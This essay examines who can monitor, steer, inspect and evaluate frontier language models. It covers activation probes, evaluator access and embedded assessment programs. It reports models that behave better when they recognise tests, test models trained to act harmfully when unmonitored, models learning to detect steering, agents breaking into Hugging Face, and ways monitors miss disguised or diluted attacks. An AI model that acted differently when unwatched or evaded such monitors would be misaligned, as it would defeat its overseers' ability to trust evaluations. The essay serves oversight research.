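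Conditional steering is harder to replace when the desired response is not a refusal. The medical models that Tripathi and colleagues steered, for example, had to resist pressure and still write a useful answer. A hospital using an API could have a second model check each message for pressure and, if it finds any, add an instruction to hold firm. This reproduces the condition but replaces the steering vector with text, which the main model may not follow.

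### Monitoring activations with a probe

A probe used as a monitor reads the activations of the model that is answering and returns a score for some concept, such as an attempted cyberattack. It needs only read access to the activations. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with the monitor that an API user would build, a language model prompted to classify requests. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test requests were inside prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary computer code.

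Such long inputs defeat the simplest kind of probe, which scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵀh_j

Here h_j is the activation vector at token j and w is the vector of the probe's learned weights. Suppose that 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, so the probe classifies the whole prompt as harmless. The researchers' better probe takes a weighted average of the scores in each stretch of ten neighboring tokens and returns the highest, which would be 10.

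The table compares these two probes with two prompted models. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The last column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

| Monitor | Overall error | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
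| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 3.71% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Probe, highest ten-token stretch | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Probe, average of all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |

The better probe came close to Flash in overall error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The two made different mistakes, so combining them works well. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error was lower than with either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

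An API user can therefore monitor text about as well as a provider with a probe can, but has to pay for a second model call each time. The hospital could afford this because its messages are short, and it could withhold each answer until the second model had checked whether the assistant gave in to a false claim. A probe could flag the problem before the assistant had written anything, but the patient would be equally safe with either method.

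The substitute, a classifier that reads the conversation, fails when what it should detect never appears in the text. For example, a model might suspect that it is being tested, or work out the correct answer and then write something else. The classifier would have to guess this from the wording.

### Protecting a model during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or give it traits not mentioned in the training data. Someone who controls the training can intervene during fine-tuning by steering the model or removing a concept from its activations.

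Suppose that v is a direction of length 1 for sycophancy, and that the hospital's old chat records would teach the model to move its activations 3 units along v. If the software adds 3v during training, the model already gives the sycophantic answers in the records, and training has little reason to change the weights in that respect. When the operator later drops the vector, the activations return to where they were before. The other approach removes the direction during training:

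h becomes h − (vᵀh)v

Once the direction v is removed, a weight change that only moves the activations along v does not affect the answers, so it cannot lower the training loss. Neither approach is guaranteed to work, because training may produce the same behavior through another direction. Removing a direction could also slow learning if the task depends on it.

After training, an operator can also subtract the vector for any unwanted trait that has appeared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions this as a possible but not established remedy for the side effects of fine-tuning.

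Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, measured a simpler remedy that also requires control of the weights. They trained a LoRA adapter that taught Gemma 2 9B to report when someone was steering it. Half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, which they had included to preserve the model's general abilities, but its score on school math problems still fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. They then multiplied the adapter by different numbers before adding it to the original weights:

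| Adapter strength | Detects steering | School math | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0% | 82.8% | 73.9% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| 1 (full adapter) | 95% | 13.0% | 51.1% |

At a strength of 0.9, the model kept the new skill and recovered some of its math ability, but no setting fully preserved both. The experiment concerns lost abilities rather than harmful traits, so it is only indirect evidence of what an operator could do about sycophancy.

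A customer of a closed fine-tuning service can do none of this and must work on the data instead. The hospital could remove records in which the assistant gave in, add examples of safe behavior, and test the tuned model on subjects other than drugs. If tests reveal a problem, further training on harmless examples may fix it, as it largely did in OpenAI's experiments with misaligned models. The hospital could also use an open-weight model's sycophancy vector to find suspicious records before uploading them, though the closed model may represent sycophancy differently.

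### What the hospital can do at each level

The table lists the options for the medical assistant. Each column also includes the options in the columns to its left, provided that the model follows instructions equally well.

| Goal | API-only | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct false claims | Write instructions and examples | Train on corrected answers | Subtract a sycophancy vector and adjust its strength |
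| Be firmer only under pressure | Check each message with a second model and add an instruction | Send patients who insist to a firmer tuned model | Let a detector on the activations control the steering |
| Answer only health questions | Write an instruction or filter requests | Train on refusals and on legitimate questions | Steer toward refusal when the health condition is not met |
| Catch bad answers | Have a second model read each answer | Train the model that does the checking | Run a probe on the activations |
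| Avoid side effects of tuning | Does not arise | Clean the data and test the result | Steer, remove a direction or scale the adapter |

The open-weight column has the most options, but a hospital that chose an open-weight model might end up with a less safe assistant, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted insistent patients better than most small open-weight models did. The extra options matter more when the provider has not trained the model against the problem, or when someone needs to check whether the training worked.

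### When a model recognizes a test

An evaluator wants to know how a model will behave in use, but can only observe it in tests. If the model recognizes a test, it may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80% of the evaluator's scenarios, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 10% = 2%

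which is a fifth of the rate in actual use. If the evaluator could reduce recognition to 20%, the measured rate would rise to 8%. Steering against test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is an attempt to do this by suppressing whatever in the activations represents the suspicion.

Anthropic's steering of Claude Mythos 5 was an attempt of this kind. One vector made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, so the ordinary tests may have made it look somewhat better than it was, though the effects of unrelated control vectors leave this uncertain. Counting the model's remarks about tests is also an incomplete measure of its suspicion, since it can suspect a test without mentioning it. An evaluator with only API access could count these remarks but could not compare the model's behavior with and without steering.

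Poser studies the problem more directly, in 24 models trained for the purpose. Half of them always choose the harmless option in a set of role-play scenarios, and the other half choose the harmful option whenever the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. The paper looks for a steering vector that would expose the second group, using only scenarios in which both groups behave well. Adding the vector made the second group choose the harmful option, but so did subtracting it, so the vector had not isolated the behavior.

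*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a forum post by one of the researchers, describes a more successful attempt on one of the deceptive models. The team took a single monitored scenario and used the model's gradients to find a vector that made a chosen answer more or less likely. The best vector gave these results on new scenarios:

| Change | Monitored scenarios that switched to the harmful option | Unmonitored scenarios that switched to the harmless option |
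|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | 93.4% | 15.9% |
| Subtract the vector | 1.1% | 83.4% |

A vector from one scenario in which the model behaved well could therefore both reveal the model's hidden behavior and suppress most of it. This result comes from one artificial model, and vectors from other scenarios worked less well. The team also had to know which answer counted as harmful, but an evaluator of a real model may not know what to look for.

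An API user who knew the cue could expose the same model with a prompt that describes a scenario without monitoring. Steering is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know which details a model relies on. Without access to activations, the evaluator has to make the whole test realistic, for example by building it from real conversations, and still can't be sure that the model treated it as real.

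### Whether models can detect steering

If a model can tell that someone is steering it, it may realize that it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the vector for a concept, such as "algorithms", to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named about 20% of the concepts without special training and with almost no false alarms.

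Detection depended on the vector's strength. At high strengths, the models became absorbed in the concept and stopped reporting on it. In one trial with a vector for "amphitheaters", the model first denied noticing anything, then corrected itself. Researchers also dispute what these reports mean. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites researchers who examined whether a model might merely find the preceding text unlikely given its altered state, without any insight into its own activations.

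Training makes models much more reliable at detecting vectors added to their activations. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of the added vectors before training and 95.5% afterwards. After training, it also named the concept in 71.2% of cases and produced no false positives. Two of the seven trained models detected at most half of the vectors.

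A simple model explains why detection is possible. Suppose that activations along a direction normally vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation σ, and that steering adds α units along it. The signal available to a detector is then

signal = α / σ

With σ = 0.5, a strength of 0.25 moves the activations by half a standard deviation, which looks like ordinary variation. A strength of 2 moves them by four standard deviations, which ordinary prompts almost never do. Gemma 2 9B roughly fit this pattern, detecting almost no vectors at strengths below 1 and more than 90% of them at a strength of 2. These strengths apply to vectors of different lengths, so they can't be compared with the 1% of typical activation size that Anthropic used on Mythos 5. Still, a model is less likely to detect an evaluator's steering if it is weak.

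The trained models had learned to recognize one family of vectors. Gemma detected 89% of difference-of-means vectors, the kind it had trained on, but only 1% of vectors built with principal component analysis, which pointed in quite different directions. It correctly ignored 94% of random vectors. An evaluator could therefore still use a kind of vector that a model has not learned to detect.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded more often after training in all five. The success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B. This was partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

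These experiments weaken the assumption that a model can't tell when it is being steered during a safety test. They don't show that any model has noticed steering during such a test and behaved better because of it, since the trained models learned from labeled examples and the Claude models answered a direct question about their thoughts. A developer who finds good behavior in a steered model should check whether the model reports the steering when asked.

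### What API users lose entirely and what they can partly replace

API customers can reduce sycophancy, make a model refuse certain requests and watch for misuse in text. Their methods may be less reliable or more expensive than those that need access to the model's internals, but customers can measure how well they work and improve them. On a strong model, they may be no worse. According to the forum post on single-example vectors, Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind reported that optimized steering vectors no longer beat prompting at making a version of Gemini 1.5 more truthful.

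The post's author replies that this result covers ordinary conditions, but safety work has to prepare for a model that is deceiving its users. A deceptive model could ignore an instruction to be honest, while a vector changes the model's computation whether or not it would obey. The Poser experiment partly supports this argument, but only for a model that researchers had trained to deceive in a simple way. Nobody outside the developer can test the argument on current closed models.

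Other things are impossible without internal access, however much effort the customer puts into prompts. An API user can't:

- read a suspicion or an intention that leaves no trace in the text,
- compare a model's behavior with and without a particular internal direction,
- keep fine-tuning from moving a model along a known harmful direction,
- confirm that a change in behavior came from the intended change inside the model.

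The hospital can usually manage without these changes because it cares about what patients read. Evaluators lose more, because they can show that a closed model behaved well in their tests but have fewer ways to find out whether it would behave well elsewhere. Whether evaluators should get more access than ordinary customers is a separate question.

### Safeguards that providers apply for every user

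A provider could use all of these methods itself, and every customer would then benefit without needing more access. This is already happening with probes. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic has built a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that reads the model's activations while it writes and looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

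z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The team estimates that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe takes so little computation that a provider can run it on every conversation.

Anthropic tried the system on live traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the existing service. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. These are the company's own results, but few customers could pay for a test of that size.

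OpenAI's comparable system starts with a fast classifier that identifies the topic, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether any part of it reads activations.

Providers choose what these safeguards detect. Google's probes target cyberattacks and Anthropic's target weapons, which are risks to the general public. Neither would flag a conversation in which a patient persuades an assistant to confirm a false claim about acetaminophen. A provider could train a probe for that, but it would have to either set one threshold for everyone, including hospitals and novelists, or let customers set their own. Letting customers set thresholds would mean offering a small part of the access that the provider now withholds.

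Providers have disclosed less about steering. None of the three providers seems to have said it steers all users' conversations to reduce sycophancy or any other trait. Anthropic came closest with its abandoned plan for hidden safeguards in Fable 5.

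## Who can control the strongest models

When a provider trains a probe to detect cyberattacks but none to detect sycophancy, it makes that choice for every customer. A hospital that uses the model can work around this choice but can't reverse it. Control over a model therefore consists of several powers held by different people.

### Four powers and who has them

Using a model means sending it requests and acting on the answers. Adapting it means changing its behavior through prompts, training or steering. Inspecting it means gathering evidence about why it behaves as it does, for example from its activations or training records. Deciding for others means setting the terms on which they can use it, such as what it refuses, which settings it accepts and when it is retired.

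| Group | Use | Adapt | Inspect | Decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Yes, including unreleased models | By any method | Everything | Yes |
| Government institutes and contracted evaluators | Sometimes before release | As their agreement permits | As their agreement permits | No, though their findings can influence a release |
| Business customers | After release | Prompts, and training on a few models | Outputs | Only for their own users |
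| Ordinary API users | After release | Prompts and settings | Outputs | Only for users of software they build |
| People who run open weights | Yes, but a weaker model | By any method | Everything in that model | Only for users of their own copy |

The developer's row describes the company as a whole, since individual engineers have only the permissions it grants them. Cloud partners fall between the rows. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sets its own dates for ending fine-tuning, so it controls some of what other people can do with models it did not develop.

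Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. The hospital decides what its patients can do with the assistant but cannot inspect the model behind it. An evaluator may see unreleased models and internal records but cannot stop a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

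### The concentration argument

The worry that a few companies have too much control over AI can be put as a short argument:

1. Some forms of control require access to a model's internals.
2. Only the developers hold the internals of the strongest models.
3. The developers therefore have control that others can neither exercise nor check.

Some forms of control require access to a model's internals, but lacking that access matters more for checking a model than for getting good behavior from it. A hospital that wants firm answers can often use a prompt instead of a steering vector. Prompting is a much poorer substitute for someone who wants to verify a developer's claims about its model, because no prompt can reveal a suspicion that never appears in the model's output.

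Anthropic's abandoned plan for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 shows how hard that checking can be. At the planned rate of 0.03% of traffic, a customer who sent 10,000 typical requests would have received about three weakened answers and had no way to tell them from ordinary mistakes. Public criticism led Anthropic to drop the plan, but only after the company had disclosed it in its own system card.

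Some outsiders also have access to a closed model's internals. Cloud partners have the weights on their servers, and a developer can let others read or change activations without giving them a copy of the weights. But the developer still chooses who gets this access. That choice matters less the better open-weight models are, because anyone who wants full control can download one instead.

### How far open-weight models trail

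Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a small gap, but Epoch's estimate is similar, and Epoch does not sell a model.

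If the gap stays at four months, the hospital could have full control over a model as capable as today's best closed one by next spring. Many hospitals take longer than that to approve new software. An overall estimate can hide differences between fields. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made a comparison that covers only cyber tasks. That comparison is more useful for judging the danger of releasing weights than for choosing a medical assistant.

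These estimates also compare only released models, and developers' staff may be using stronger ones. In November, the evaluation nonprofit METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the study covers three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models trail releases by four months, then the best open model is seven months behind the one the developer's staff can use.

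A gap that stays constant in months can also grow in capability. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose the leading developer used to gain one point a month on some index and now gains 1.9. A competitor four months behind used to trail by 4 points and now trails by 7.6.

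The strongest models are closed, so only a few companies have full control over them. Others are likely to have full control over models as capable as today's strongest within months, as long as open-weight developers keep up and keep publishing their weights.

### The hardware for a trillion-weight model

Permission to run a model is of little use without the hardware to run it. The vLLM-Lens developers tested their probes on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. An H200, the processor in NDIF's largest machine, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many H200s a trillion-weight model needs just to hold its weights.

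| Storage per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,000 GB | 15 |
| 1 byte | 1,000 GB | 8 |
| Half a byte | 500 GB | 4 |

At one byte per weight, a machine with eight processors has 128 gigabytes left for the conversations it is handling. Many models of this size use only part of their weights for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part.

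Steering adds almost nothing to these requirements. With a hidden width of 8,000 and 60 layers, a separate two-byte vector for every layer takes up

8,000 × 60 × 2 = 960,000 bytes

or less than one megabyte. Training every weight is much harder. A common setup keeps about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, which comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or 114 processors. An adapter avoids most of that cost, so in practice people who run very large open models can steer them and train adapters but seldom retrain them completely.

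If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the eight-processor machine costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous service. A large hospital might pay that, while a small clinic would probably choose an API. A researcher who needs ten hours to test a steering vector would pay $240. Hardware costs therefore prevent many organizations from offering a steered model to the public, but they prevent far fewer people from studying one.

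### The case for leaving control with the provider

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone who has the weights can weaken the model's safety training by steering the model or by fine-tuning it on a handful of harmful examples, so each user decides whether to keep the developer's precautions.

A provider that keeps the weights can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. If it finds a new jailbreak, for example, it can retrain the model or add a probe. When the developer of an open-weight model publishes a fix, each user has to install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model won't. The provider can also see patterns across accounts, such as one person spreading a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

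Bucknall and Trager (2023) argue in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that keeping weights private also slows the spread of harmful capabilities, which gives governments and civil society more time to prepare. The four-month estimate gives a rough idea of how much time. If open models reach the same capability four months later, the provider's monitoring prevents misuse only during those months. A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software that the new models can break into.

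This argument is strongest when the threat is misuse by customers and weaker when it is a failure inside the company. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety-testing organization Apollo Research, argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model before release, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The provider's power to restrict its customers did not help either. People who trust providers to monitor and correct their models therefore have a reason to want outsiders to check how well the providers do it.

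### What evaluators received before September 2026

Outside evaluators usually got access similar to what customers get, but somewhat earlier. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies often limited them to sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and gave them days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

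A short test can miss rare failures. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

0.999ⁿ

which is 61% for 500 runs and 0.7% for 5,000. An evaluator who has time for only 500 runs will probably report that nothing happened. More time also lets evaluators repair faulty tests, which can reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers.

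Governments have had access by agreement with the companies. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes that test AI models.

Some evaluators have inspected a company's evidence as well as its models. When METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that the public version leaves out. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR marks where its conclusions depend on evidence readers cannot see. Such a review can test a company's reasoning, but it cannot replace experiments on the model.

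The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or other, more innovative processes, but does not specify what any of these includes. Charnock and colleagues propose a reading:

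| Wording in the code | Proposed access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Prompts and answers, with minimal information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | Limited access to internals, with substantial information | A large increase in capability |
| More innovative processes | Full access to internals, with comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

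Under this interpretation, a company could meet the code's terms for a minor update without showing evaluators any of the model's activations. Evaluators could steer a model only at the highest level of access. This is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

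On September 18, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

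On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*). By late November, no METR assessment based on this access seems to have appeared.

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic develops its models, done under an earlier arrangement, shows what an outsider can learn from a company's records. METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which an API customer could not have determined.

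Anthropic also redacted parts of the study. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others accelerate too. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR for some of the detail, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

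### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks and different access.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
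| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints to sample from, records of the run and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

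This is more than outsiders usually received. Training checkpoints let an evaluator see when a behavior appeared, and raw reasoning can contain plans missing from the final answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, whereas Apollo's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a week.

The assessors' access is also less than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its six-week pilot starts in early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't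 be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. An employee might also lack access to many of a company's projects, so the promise of "employee-like" access was always vague. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a more basic omission.

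METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why time and scope matter. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

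Access to offices, documents and colleagues does not necessarily include access to activations. Of the four assignments, only Goodfire's is explicitly about a model's internals. The terms thezvi quotes for the other three cover models, checkpoints, records and tools for independent testing, but do not mention reading or changing activations. Goodfire has experience relevant to the task because it once sold steering through its Ember API. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings.

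### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators give the public little help if they can't publish the problems they find. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals.

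Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and redacted only confidential information.

Transluce's terms are an example of such a compromise. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack involved risks that arise before a model is released. If Transluce found a serious flaw in an internal model, OpenAI and the committee would learn of it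 but customers would not.

Apollo Research, by contrast, can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

These arrangements weaken the concentration argument's conclusion but don't refute it. Outsiders can now check some of what the developers of the strongest models do. However, the developers still choose who checks and what those outsiders see, and customers have gained no new power to adapt a model.

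### Structured access as a middle position

Developers could give trusted outsiders more control without releasing the weights. They could do this through structured access, a term Bucknall and Trager take from the researcher Toby Shevlane. It means a controlled interface that lets people work with a model while preventing them from misusing or copying it. An API is the most familiar example, and hosted steering is another.

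Bucknall and Trager asked what model access safety researchers would need. They counted the kinds of access that published papers had relied on and interviewed AI researchers. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could observe a behavior but not explain it, because they did not know enough about the model's design or training.

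The access researchers needed varied by field. Most evaluations in 2023 required only the ability to send many prompts, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, often had to read and change its internals. The researchers agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for safety tests but disagreed about how attainable they were.

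Bucknall and Trager recommended a special API with five core features for sufficiently trusted researchers. Ordinary APIs have since moved away from several of them:

| Recommended feature | Ordinary access to closed models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information about a model's size, training and data | Limited; OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Token scores and a choice of sampling methods | Mostly gone from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models |
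| Stable versions that stay available | Providers retire models, sometimes with two or three months' notice |
| Fine-tuning, with details of the procedure | Ending at OpenAI, gone for Claude, available for some Google and Amazon models |
| Families of models that differ in one known respect | Several sizes for sale, without full details of how they differ |

Providers may have good commercial reasons for these changes, but researchers now need a special agreement for experiments that any customer could once run through the public API, such as reading a frontier model's token scores.

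The list of core features does not include changing activations, although the study found that some useful research requires it. NDIF and the vLLM tools have since shown that a server can make these changes for its users. For a closed model, the main difficulty is returning enough information for research without leaking the weights. A provider could run an evaluator's probe and return one score per conversation. A test with 300 conversations would reveal 300 numbers, whereas a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains almost 17 million. For steering, the evaluator could submit a vector and receive only text.

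Charnock and colleagues list ordinary security measures for when evaluators need to see more. A company can record every operation, issue accounts that expire, limit each evaluator to the information the task requires, or keep sensitive work in a supervised room. These measures take staff time, which the researchers count as a drawback, but other industries already use them for inspections.

Evaluators also have reason to hide their test questions from developers, because a company that sees them could train its model to pass. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers describe a confidential evaluation in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. In one biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely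 on them for large computations.

Even with a well-designed interface, someone has to settle disputes about what an evaluator may do. In OpenAI's pilot, the company decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce asks to read or change a model's activations, the public should therefore be able to learn whether OpenAI agreed.
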